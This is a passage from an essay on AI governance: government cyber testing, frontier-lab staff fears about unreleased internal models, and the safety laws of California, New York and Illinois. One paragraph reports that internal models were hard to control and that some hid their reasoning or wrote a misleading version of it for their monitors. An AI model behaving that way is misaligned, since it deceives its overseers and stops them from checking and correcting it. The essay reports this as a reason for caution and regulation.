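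The December tests were more useful to people outside OpenAI. AISI says it tracks progress in hacking to help governments prepare, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. The NCSC had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and it responded to the results by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it tells organisations that their risks have changed. If companies repair their networks because of that advice, an attack by a stolen or badly controlled model becomes less likely to succeed, whichever developer built the model. This would be a counterexample to premise 3, though it is too early to know how many companies will act.

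### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the people who build AI models think the strongest ones should never be released to the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff no longer believe their companies can release their best internal models safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

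In September, Fortune (2026) had already reported a warning from Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned. He said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Mills does not say what share of the staff hold these views, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, Mills's report suggests that tests have persuaded some people with influence over the race that the race is going too fast. Without the tests, staff would have learned about the same behaviour later, from accidents. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to its delay in training a recent model. Delaying training slows the race more than delaying release, because it postpones the next model's development as well as its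 sale.

Keeping a model inside the company could instead work like moving nuclear tests underground. Customers would no longer be exposed to it, and the public might stop worrying, while the company used it to build a stronger successor. Anthropic already does some of this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so this doesn't prove that the company withheld it out of fear. The company also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

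### Three state laws

Three American states have turned some of the companies' own safety practices into legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to developers that train a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, and they must publish a report on each new leading model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

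New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same date. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

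Companies voluntarily published frameworks and reports on new models before any state required them. OpenAI published such a report with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic also voluntarily included outside review in its policy, though a company that chooses its own reviewer is under less pressure than one that must undergo an audit every year. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the protection of employees are based much less on company practice.

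The voluntary frameworks probably made the laws easier to pass. In 2024 California's legislature approved a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 mostly required what the largest companies were already doing, and Anthropic endorsed it. Without that practice, legislators would have had to design the duties from scratch and defend them against companies that called them unworkable. But a state with no company frameworks to copy might also have passed something stricter after the first serious incident.

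Critics can argue that the laws make it easier for companies to continue developing AI. Neither California nor New York sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and each company writes its own framework. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic or OpenAI from loosening their promises under competitive pressure. It does make ignoring a promise riskier while that promise is in force, but a company's compliance may also falsely reassure customers that its model is safe.

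So far the laws have grown stricter, more like the Montreal Protocol than the test ban. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois revived the idea of compulsory audits less than two years after Newsom's veto. No single developer can block a stricter state law, although Congress could override all three. From 2027, SB 53 also requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers.

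California's law also covers some models that companies use only internally. A large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office can learn from these summaries that a company is relying on a model the company considers too dangerous to sell, but the office has no power under the law to order the company to stop.
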